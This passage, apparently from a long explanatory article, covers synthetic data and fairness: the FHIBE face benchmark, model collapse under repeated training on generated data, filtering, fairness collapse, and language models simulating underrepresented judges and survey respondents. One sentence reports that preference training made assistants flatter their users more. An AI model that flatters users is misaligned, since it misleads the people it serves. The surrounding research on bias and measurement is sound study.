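The reply is good, but it supports a narrower use of synthetic faces than certifying that a system is fair. A controlled comparison isolates the effect of skin color only if the generator changes nothing else, and generators often change other things. The comparison is also a poor measure of how large the gap is in practice. In the example, the detector fails dark-skinned people more often even though skin color is not the direct cause, and measuring how much more often would require photographs from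 actual use.

### A benchmark of volunteers

Sony AI took a different approach with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for testing whether computer vision systems work equally well for different people. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* reports 10,318 images of nearly 2,000 people. The participants come from 81 countries or regions and were told about the project and its risks before they consented, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Developers may not use the images for training, except to train tools that reduce bias. This restriction helps keep the images useful for testing, because a model trained on them could do well on the test without working equally well for other people.

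FHIBE can also help to separate causes. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), it supports comparisons by characteristics of the person, the camera and the surroundings, such as lighting and distance. A developer can therefore compare dark-skinned and light-skinned people photographed in similar light. This comparison is less exact than one between generated pictures, because no two real people differ only in skin color. However, the faces are real, so no generator can have distorted them.

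Participants in FHIBE described themselves more often than participants in other data sets did, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して* (2025), a Japanese summary of the study that introduced FHIBE. Self-description matters because classifiers that label faces by race are least reliable for minorities. According to the same summary, the data set was difficult and expensive to make. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) reports that it took three years.

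Even so, FHIBE is small for testing rare groups. A group that makes up 5 percent of the participants has only about 100 people. If a system is tested on one picture of each person and works for 80 percent of them, the margin of error is again about 8 percentage points either way. FHIBE has about five pictures per person, but the extra pictures narrow the margin less than 400 additional people would, because a system that fails on one picture of a person is more likely to fail on the others. Volunteers may also differ from the people a system will be used on. A developer who needs a more precise estimate for one group will have to recruit more of its members.

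## Training repeatedly on generated data: what happens to rare groups

In most of the cases so far, developers trained a generator on real data and used its output once. But synthetic examples can also end up in the next generator's training data. A hospital may retrain on files that include synthetic patient records, and a company that collects text and pictures from the web also collects the output of earlier models. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. It threatens rare groups in particular, even if every generator in the chain is unbiased.

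### How chance removes a group

Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of a population, and a developer trains a generator on 100 random records. The chance that none of the records comes from the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A generator trained only on such a sample will not produce any records from the group, and neither will the next generator if it trains only on the first one's output.

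A group that survives one round faces the same risk in the next. If each generator exactly reproduces the shares in its training sample, and each new sample contains 100 records drawn from that generator, the chance that the group has disappeared is 53 percent after two samples and about 76 percent after six. The group's average share across many such chains stays at 1 percent, because its share grows in the few chains where it survives. But a developer runs only one chain, which will probably lose the group.

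Larger samples slow this down. In a sample of 10,000, the group has about 100 records and will almost never vanish in one round, but its share still drifts. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes such a chain as a random walk, in which a model's estimates take a random step each round and the typical step shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

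Variety also shrinks within the population as a whole, though more slowly. If each generator estimates the average and variance of blood pressure from 100 values, then draws 100 new values for its successor, chance multiplies the variance each round by a factor that averages 1. But a fall of 20 percent followed by a rise of 20 percent leaves only 96 percent of the original variance, so in a typical chain the variance falls by about 1 percent a round and halves in about 70 rounds. In a similar experiment, *ForTIFAI* (2025) found that both standard estimates and deliberately noisy ones led to collapse, but the noisy ones did so much sooner.

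The best-known account of the problem is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates its result for normal distributions. If each round's synthetic data replace the previous data, the variance eventually falls to zero, and the average squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

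### Keeping real data in the mix

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to them. Kazdan and colleagues later worked out what happens to a normal distribution in this case. As Qiao and colleagues report, if each round adds n examples to the pool, the expected variance settles at

original variance × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

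The remaining variance is 98 percent of the original with 100 examples per round and 92 percent with 20. The loss is limited because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. The second batch makes up half of the pool, the third a third, and so on, so each batch's random errors matter less.

Keeping the real data also prevents a rare group from vanishing from the pool, but its share can still shrink. If the generators leave out a group that makes up 1 percent of the real data, adding nine synthetic batches, each the same size as the real data, will reduce the group's share of the pool to 0.1 percent.

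Developers can also add newly collected real data in every round. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyzed chains in which a share α of each training set is new real data and the rest comes from the previous generator. If the generators are fairly accurate, an error made m rounds ago has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − α)²ᵐ

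When half of the training data is real, less than 2 percent of an error remains after three rounds, compared with 53 percent when only a tenth is real. However, if every round adds a new error of at least a certain size, the chain of models never returns to the true distribution.

In an experiment with artificial data, Khelifa and colleagues found that the distribution stayed stable for 20 rounds with 90 percent real data, spread out somewhat with 50 percent, and scattered widely with 10 percent. Repeated training on generated data can therefore reduce accuracy by making the distribution too wide as well as too narrow. The researchers measured error with the chi-squared divergence, which covers the whole distribution and changes little when a small group is missing. A generator that omits a group making up 1 percent of the data but is otherwise perfect has a divergence of only 0.01.

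A simple calculation shows what a persistent error can do to such a group. Suppose every generator produces only 80 percent as many members of the group as its training data contain. The group's share of the generated data then settles at these levels:

| New real data in each round | Group's share, relative to its true share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 29% |
| None | 0% |

A generator trained once, on real data alone, would produce 80 percent. Repeated training with plenty of new real data is therefore hardly worse than a single round, but no amount of real data corrects the generator's own error.

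### Do chains converge to the majority?

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied two kinds of chains of models in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In the first, each classifier learned from labels predicted by the previous classifier. In the second, each generator also learned from images made by the previous generator. They used images of handwritten digits and house numbers, colored to create artificial groups, and two face datasets, CelebA and FairFace.

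In one study, researchers conclude that chains of generators eventually converge to the majority. The clearest example is CelebA, where faces were grouped by gender and the minority group's share of the generated pictures fell to zero. Results on the other datasets were mixed. The handwritten digits came to look like an 8, or like all the digits on top of one another, which made one label dominant but hardly changed the balance of groups. Among the house numbers, pictures from the majority group with the favorable label grew to 60 percent of the total. The FairFace pictures deteriorated badly, but their groups and labels stayed balanced.

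Even the balanced counts for FairFace are uncertain, because a classifier had to assign groups to badly distorted faces. The generated pictures could no longer train a useful classifier after about 15 rounds for handwritten digits, 5 for house numbers and 1 to 5 for faces. Using real data for half of the training set greatly slowed the decline.

A developer who compared each classifier only with its predecessor would have missed the loss of accuracy. Each classifier in the chains agreed almost perfectly with the previous one's labels, and the gap between groups appeared to be almost zero. But on real test pictures, accuracy for both kinds of digits had fallen by 10 to 15 percentage points after 40 rounds.

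Wyllie and colleagues also tested a correction called STAR, based on algorithmic reparation, the idea that models should redress past discrimination. In each round, STAR draws more examples than it needs and tries to fill an equal quota for each combination of group and label. If a combination has too few examples, STAR fills the remaining places at random.

For example, in a batch of 100 pictures divided among four cells, each cell has a quota of 25. With the usual settings, STAR would choose the batch from 125 pictures. A cell that makes up 4 percent of these has only five pictures, so STAR can raise its share from 4 to about 5 percent. If the next generator reproduces the new share, the gains compound and the cell will be near its quota after about eight rounds, but a cell that has already vanished will stay at zero.

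In the chains of classifiers, STAR reduced unfairness for the handwritten digits, the house numbers and CelebA. It did not help with FairFace, because the first generator had already failed to produce enough faces from the smaller racial groups. Wyllie and colleagues found that applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than applying it only to the classifiers. But it lowered accuracy for the handwritten digits and CelebA, and it made two fairness measures worse for the house numbers. Repeatedly choosing the same rare examples can also expose them to more labeling errors and make them deteriorate faster.

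The equal quotas reflect a choice about what a fair population should look like. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that no mix of groups is neutral or objectively best, and they do not claim that their simulations achieve justice.

### A group that keeps its size but loses its core

A group's share can stay the same while its most typical members disappear. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied this with small pictures, 80 percent T-shirts and 20 percent bags. They defined the core of the bag category as the pictures that a classifier recognized as bags with at least its median confidence for real bags.

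In the main example, each generator trained on 72 new real pictures and 56 from the previous generator. After six rounds, the core had shrunk to 57 percent of its original share. Counting bags alone would not have revealed this, because the classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags.

In these runs, the researchers added random noise to the synthetic pictures' compressed codes before passing the pictures on. The noise turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier labeled as bags, raising the bags' share of the synthetic pictures by about 2 points in each round. It also made typical bags less typical, lowering the core's share of the synthetic pictures from 6.5 to 2.8 percent. Without the noise, the core kept 82 percent of its original share, so the 57 percent figure should not be read as the normal result of six rounds.

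The researchers wanted to forecast such losses without running hundreds of chains for every possible setting. They separated the part that follows from counting from the part that depends on the generator:

1. Train generators for a single round on sets with different numbers of bags, and record what they produce.
2. For each possible number of bags in one round, use these results to calculate the probability of every possible number in the next round.
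3. Repeat the calculation for six rounds, then estimate how often the core will have lost more than half of its share.

If g is the share of bags that a generator produces, the number of bags in the next training set is

Binomial(72, 0.2) + Binomial(56, g)

The first term is the new real bags, about 14 in each round, and the second is the synthetic ones. The full method also tracks the core and the effect of the noise. Zhang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before running new chains to check them:

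| Noise | Real pictures out of 128 | Forecast risk of losing over half the core | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| No | 72 | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Yes | 72 | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Yes | 112 | 10.3% | 7.8% |

The forecasts were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 10.8 for a simpler forecast that assumed each generator copies the shares in its training data. More real data clearly reduced the risk, and noise increased it.

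Rarer categories fared worse even without noise. When bags made up 1.25 to 12.5 percent of the pictures, the risk of losing more than half of the core exceeded 20 percent in 15 of 16 settings. Each training set had only 128 pictures, so the smallest share was one or two bags.

The method assumes that generators respond to their training data in roughly the same way in every round. In tests on artificial data, the method worked for nine of ten kinds of generator, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 points. It failed for a standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method, with an average error of 16.4 points. In a test of that generator, nearly half of the examples on the rare side were outliers by the sixth round. The picture experiments cover only one pair of categories, so the figures may not apply to groups of people.

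### When filtering speeds up the loss

Developers often filter synthetic data to remove poor examples, which can prevent collapse if the filter accurately distinguishes good examples from bad. But many organizations can compare synthetic examples only with their own data, which may represent just part of the population. Qiao and colleagues prove that filtering this way can cause collapse even when the developer keeps all the old data.

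In their model, the developer keeps the synthetic examples closest to a fixed target, such as the average patient at one hospital. As the rounds continue, the pool's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero. The proof assumes normal distributions and a starting point close enough to the target.

The effect can be large even if the target is exactly right. If a developer keeps the quarter of a normal distribution closest to its average, the selected examples have about 3 percent of the original variance. After ten rounds of adding a selection as large as the original dataset, the whole pool has about 10 percent of the original variance. The original data remain in the pool but make up only one eleventh of it. Keeping old data works without a filter because the new examples are about as varied as the old ones.

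Qiao and colleagues then tested filters on real picture collections for ten rounds. They divided the real pictures very unevenly among ten imaginary organizations, which used them to judge synthetic ones. The next table shows recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real pictures the generator reproduces:

| How the developer chose pictures | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
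| Closest to the local average | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the local spread | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Using a shared reference | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, both local filters preserved less variety than random choice. On STL-10, they preserved slightly more, but overall image quality was worse. All the filters helped on CelebA, possibly because faces have so much in common that even a biased sample is useful for filtering. When the organizations had representative samples instead, filtering reduced collapse.

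The shared reference in the last row combines information from all ten organizations without requiring them to share their original pictures. It gave the best results on all three collections, but it depends on the organizations together covering the whole population. If none of them has patients from a small group, sharing references will not add that group.

Filters can also shrink a group because the generator produces poor images of its members, as with the Asian patients in the chest X-ray study by Moroianu and colleagues. If later generators trained on the images that passed the filter, without correcting the imbalance, the group could shrink further in every round.

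### Does bias appear before collapse?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that repeated training on synthetic text makes a language model more biased before its general abilities clearly decline. They call this "fairness collapse". They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions.

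The model trained first on the real biographies, then on biographies it had generated, with a new set replacing the previous one in each round. The researchers used two methods to generate them. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of a real biography, so about half of the text was still human-written. In the few-shot version, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones.

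For the test, the model read real biographies it had not trained on and chose between the person's actual profession and a related one. Each profession's gender gap is the equal opportunity gap between its men and women. The researchers squared the 28 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

In a control, the model trained repeatedly on the real biographies. The first pass used real biographies in every case. In the table, the first figure is the combined gender gap in points, and the second is the percentage score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

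| Training pass | Real text only | Seeded | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 |
| 3 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 |
| 5 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 |
| 6 | – | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 |

The control strongly suggests that synthetic text increased the gap. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points with real text but exceeded 13.2 in every synthetic round. This was also true when the researchers started each round from the same model instead of continuing to train the previous one.

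The evidence that bias increases before MMLU falls is weaker. The gap widened in the first synthetic round, while MMLU hardly changed in the seeded version. But the gap's largest increase, from 15.9 to 20.4, came after MMLU had fallen from 42.1 to 35.5. MMLU also fell almost as far with real text alone, which suggests that much of the decline in the seeded version came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies.

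Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version as the gap grew. It also improved in the control, to 12.0. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and synthetic text may have become easier to predict, so the improvement does not show that the model still handled real text well.

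In the few-shot version, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then shrank almost to its starting level. The gender gap for attorneys, for instance, went from 44 points to almost zero. The gap shrank because performance got worse, not because the model recovered. MMLU accuracy fell to about chance, and accuracy on professions fell from 80 to 72 percent.

Some of the changes look like noise. In the seeded version, the gap for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points in successive rounds. In the round where the combined figure reached 20.4, physicians, attorneys and interior designers together account for more than half of the sum of squared gaps. The researchers do not report repeated runs, so chance may have affected the exact size and timing of the peak.

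Other measures of bias also moved in different directions. In the seeded version, a score based on gender stereotypes doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On another test, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical version rose from 58 to 61 percent before ending at 56 percent. The study supports a warning about bias in synthetic text but does not establish that bias reliably appears before collapse.

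### What this implies for a single round

If a developer trains one generator on real data and adds its output to those data only once, the rare group's real records remain in the training set and the generator's errors can't build up over repeated rounds. Predictions that variety will eventually fall to zero are about repeated training, so they don't show whether one round of augmentation will help.

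Large experiments with a single round of training on generated data gave mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster when a third of their training data was web text rephrased by another model than when all of it was ordinary web text. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. Synthetic textbooks alone were notably worse, as was a mixture with two thirds textbooks, but a mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web text.

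The type of synthetic data and its share of the mixture therefore matter even in a single round of training. Kang and colleagues think their results with synthetic textbooks fit the predictions of model collapse, while those with rephrased text do not. Rephrasing may preserve more variety because it starts from complete real documents, whereas the textbooks were generated from keywords. But the study mainly measured average prediction error across several kinds of text, so the effect on small groups is unknown.

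The biography experiment also shows that one round can be enough to increase bias. When Proskurina and colleagues began each round from the same starting model, the gap in the seeded version rose from 13.2 to 17.5 points in the first synthetic round. The next four rounds added little, leaving the gap at 17.9 points. However, the synthetic biographies replaced the real ones, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the researchers had kept both.

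A single round can also turn into a loop by accident. If the hospital stores generated B patients in the same file as real ones, a colleague may later train a new generator on all of them. The hospital can prevent this by labeling every synthetic record and training each new generator only on the real ones. A company that collects text from the web usually has no such labels, so it may be part of a loop without knowing how many rounds its data have been through.

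## Language models standing in for underrepresented people in preference data

A language model trained only on web text continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on preference data, which show which of several answers a person liked best. The people who supply these judgments influence how the assistant treats everyone else, and some groups supply very few. Researchers and developers therefore sometimes ask another language model to judge answers as a member of one of these groups would.

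### How judgments shape an assistant

Each record contains a prompt x, the answer a person preferred, y₁, and an answer they liked less, y₂. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this quantity for each record:

−log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The quantity falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely and the other less likely.

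People often disagree, and pooling their judgments favors the majority heavily. If a share p of the judges prefers answer A to answer B, the average of this quantity is lowest once training has multiplied the odds of A against B by

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 58 when 60 percent of judges prefer A and about 3.5 billion when 90 percent do. Training usually stops long before the factor gets that large, but it still shifts the model toward A. A group that supplies 10 percent of the judgments and always prefers B will rarely see B, and raising its share to 40 percent would not change which answer the model gives more often. The group's judgments matter more when its members ask different questions from other people. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out in *PRISM-X* (2026), even a pooled model can learn different preferences for different prompts.

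### Whose judgments are scarce

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference data have come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. PRISM, a 2023 dataset, was an attempt to improve on this. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and rated answers from 21 language models. Yet more than 65 percent of them were White, and more than 40 percent came from the United States or the United Kingdom, which leaves an average of about 12 people for each of the other countries.

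A later collection, Community Alignment, has about 3,500 participants but covers only five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about them.

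The same work also identifies a lack of variety in the answers people are asked to judge. Language models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, and people can only choose among the answers they see. If all four candidates recommend putting a career first, no judge can show a preference for putting family first. Recruiting more judges from a small group would not solve this problem, so Community Alignment uses candidates that were deliberately generated to differ from one another.

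### A judgment as a missing value

A developer simulates a judge by writing a prompt that describes a person. The prompt in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a gender, race, age and education, and instructs the model to imagine having these characteristics and rate an assistant's answer. The rating replaces the missing one that a real person with that description would have given, much as an imputed answer fills a blank in a survey.

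The polling organization with 900 unanswered questionnaires could do the same by asking a language model to answer for each person. Ordinary imputation would estimate the relationship between age and trust from the 100 real replies. The language model would instead rely on a relationship learned mostly from text other people wrote, so it is an external source.

Asking the model 20 times for each person would not make this proper multiple imputation. Because the same model would produce every file, the differences between files would reflect only random word choice, not how wrong the model may be about the group.

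### Early results with American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the idea of "silicon sampling" using GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They took the profiles of real people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and turned each into a short first-person description. The model then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. The estimated vote for the whole population is

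Σ P(vote | description) × P(description)

The survey supplies the second factor, so the method corrects for internet users not being a representative sample of the public. The first factor comes from the model, and the method works only if that factor is accurate.

GPT-3's estimate for voters as a whole was close to the survey result in 2012, with support for the Republican candidate at 39.1 percent, compared with 40.4 percent among the people surveyed. The next table uses tetrachoric correlations to show how closely simulated and real votes matched person by person. These correlations estimate how strongly two yes-or-no measures would be related if each reflected an underlying continuous scale.

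| Voters | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Black voters | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The descriptions included party and ideology, which strongly predict votes in the United States. Pure independents have no party to mention, and in 2020 the model matched only 53 percent of their votes, about the same as chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict. That is a reasonable defense, but a substitute would be most useful for the people whose answers are hardest to predict.

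The overall errors were not stable either. GPT-3 underestimated Donald Trump's support by 4.5 points in 2016 and overestimated it by 6 points in 2020, so adjusting the 2020 estimate for the 2016 error would have made it worse.

### Plausible averages, too little variety

Political scientists later gave ChatGPT 3.5 a harder task, using the profiles of 7,530 people from the same election surveys. They asked it how warmly each person would feel toward groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every simulated average came within one standard deviation of the real one, which is a lenient standard because real people's feelings vary widely. The simulated answers also varied much less than the real ones.

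The simulated answers were less accurate about relationships between variables. When the researchers estimated how age, race, income and other traits were associated with these feelings, 48 percent of the estimates differed significantly between the real and simulated answers, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The narrow spread of the simulated answers also made the sample sizes needed for new surveys look too small. Based on the simulated answers, 33 people would be enough to detect a change in hostility between the parties, but based on the real answers, nearly ten times as many would be needed. The same prompt also gave noticeably different results in July 2023 than in April, after the company had updated the model.

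In 2025 the polling company Verasight tested several language models on current political questions. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. According to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed overall figures by 4 to 23 points. The average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders, although the real figure for such a small group is uncertain.

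Results depend heavily on the topic. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method that asks a model for a written opinion of a product and then converts the text to a score. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked the products almost as consistently as people do when they answer the same survey twice. The paper also cites a test with the European Social Survey, in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Telling the model each person's country raised the correlation to 0.52, which leaves nearly three quarters of the variation between countries unexplained.

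More detailed descriptions of simulated people do not reliably help. In a study of visual design, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated people with elaborate profiles had much the same preferences as those with no profile. Newer models have not removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that every model it tested did far worse than local people on questions about Bangladeshi culture.

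### Portraits drawn by outsiders

A simulated person's errors can also reflect who wrote the training text. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that writers rarely state their identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone describing blind people as from a blind writer. A model told to speak as a blind person may then reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

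To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers measured whether answers from four language models were closer to the self-descriptions or to the imitations. On a question about what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not see pictures of crowds at the border.

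White people are hardly a marginalized group, so underrepresentation is not the only cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, which leaves others to write about it. Replacing a label such as "a Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, probably because people's names often appear alongside what they write.

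The models also made every group seem more uniform than it is. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically took only three of five possible positions. When describing nonbinary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having others ignore their pronouns, while real participants differed in which pronouns they used and what they thought "nonbinary" meant. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

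Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model would score best under such training by giving a 10 percent probability to a view held by 10 percent of people. All four models had also been trained to follow instructions, which may matter more. Preference training, as described above, can turn a 60 percent majority into near certainty.

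The study found little misportrayal in judgments of whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. Choosing between an assistant's answers is more like this task than like describing one's life, but the study tested toxicity judgments on only three messages.

### When a profile makes the judge worse

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) examined such judgments on a larger scale. It compared 43,402 ratings by 971 people with those of 23 open models, with and without a profile of the group in question. The ratings measured how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale.

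They compared whole distributions because averages can hide disagreement. For one comment, two men chose the second-lowest rating for offensiveness and two chose the middle one. Among four women, two chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but a model that matched the men would miss the division among the women. The score for similarity is

s = 1 − EMD / 4

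The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the share of ratings that would have to move to make the distributions equal, multiplied by how many steps they move. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Without a demographic profile, every model trained to follow instructions matched White people's ratings better than those of Black or Asian people. Telling these models to judge as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black people's ratings of offensiveness by 0.074, equivalent to moving a further 30 percent of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. For Black women, similarity fell by 0.087.

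The reason becomes clear when the ratings are converted to a 100-point scale. The first column of figures shows how far each group's ratings of offensiveness really differed from the average, and the second shows how far the profile moved the models:

| Group | Real difference | Change caused by profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
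| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Women rated the texts almost exactly as everyone else did, but giving the models a female profile made them rate the texts as more offensive. For Black people, the profile exaggerated a real difference by about half. Models whose ratings rose more generally matched people less well. A model's starting point therefore matters too, because even a shift in the right direction can worsen the match if its ratings are already high enough.

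Unlike instruction-trained models, models without instruction training moved closer to every group on average when given a profile, although they began further from people's ratings. They also spread their predictions over all five options, while instruction-trained models concentrated theirs on one or two. This difference supports the suspicion that later training contributes to flattening. Larger models were better judges overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the best current models might do better.

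The groups that language models simulate worst differ between tasks. On opinion surveys, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated answers were closest to real ones for Black people and furthest for White people. But when the same models wrote self-descriptions, those for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were less varied and more stereotyped than those for other groups. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that reproduces a group's survey answers will also reproduce that group's judgments of text.

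### Simulated users beside the people they copy

Kirk and colleagues compared real and simulated preferences for whole conversations. Two years after PRISM, they invited its participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries tried four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's PRISM preferences and the third on the same data with adjustments for each person. The fourth was an ordinary Llama model given a description of the user.

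After seeing one answer from each assistant, people chose the individually adjusted one 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent, the ordinary one 22.0 percent and the one with a description 17.7 percent. Training on real preferences from a varied group therefore improved the assistant in the judgment of the people who supplied them. Adding a description made people less likely to choose the assistant, largely because it led to shorter answers. However, training on preferences also made the assistants flatter their users more.

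The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and wishes for how AI should behave. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four assistants much as people did. The correlations between the estimated strengths were 0.98 and 0.99, though this is an easy test because there were only four assistants to rank.

The results were much weaker for individuals. A simulated user picked a person's favorite assistant 40 percent of the time when it read that person's real conversations and 32 percent of the time when it held its own, compared with 25 percent by chance. People are not perfectly consistent either, but the favorite implied by their own scores matched their ranking 69 percent of the time.

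Simulated users who held their own conversations preferred the assistant shown first in 45 percent of trials and the one shown last in only 7 percent, while people slightly preferred the last. Random ordering stops this bias from favoring one assistant, but many of the judgments still contain little information. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones. They talked about remote work and universal basic income, while people raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Treating their judgments as 530 independent opinions would overstate the evidence, as with any imputed answers.

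### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A small sample of real answers can remove a model's average error. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a group approves of an assistant's answers. A language model predicts 60 percent, based on the profiles of a very large sample of the group. The developer also asks 200 randomly chosen members, and 46 percent of them approve. The model predicted 58 percent for those same 200, which is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the group is 60 − 12, or 48 percent.

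This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Kulynych and colleagues recommend for mixing real and predicted answers. A more general version is

estimate = real average + λ × (prediction for everyone − prediction for those who answered)

With λ = 1, this gives 46 + (60 − 58), or 48 percent again. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the model and reports 46 percent. The model's average error cancels out for any λ because it affects both predictions equally.

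The best λ depends on r, the correlation between predicted and real answers across people, and equals r if both sets of answers vary equally. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate becomes 46 + 0.5 × 2, or 47 percent. The choice of λ matters because predictions add noise. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is no more precise than the 200 real answers alone at a correlation of 0.5, and less precise at lower correlations.

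With the best λ, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − r², so n real answers are worth about n / (1 − r²):

| Correlation | Value of 200 real answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.1. Even millions of simulated answers cannot reduce it further, because the limit depends on how well the model distinguishes between people.

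Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3's predictions matched 89 percent of all votes in 2020, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.78. At that level, 200 real answers combined with the predictions would be about as informative as 500 real answers alone. For pure independents the correlation was close to zero, so the predictions would add almost nothing.

A correction for the whole population can also leave a small group's estimate wrong. If the model overstates approval by 12 points on average but by 30 in one group, subtracting 12 leaves that group's estimate 18 points too high. The developer needs a separate correction for that group, but if it makes up 5 percent of a random sample of 200, it has only ten people. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the model's answers and theirs, the standard error for the group would be about 14 points.

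As in the hospital poll, the estimate will also be biased if people who dislike the assistant are less likely to answer. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* combines persona ratings with adjustments for who answered. "Doubly robust" methods give the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the adjustments are correct. In one of the paper's tests, language models also simulated the "human" ratings, including the decision not to answer. This test can check the statistics, but not whether personas resemble people.

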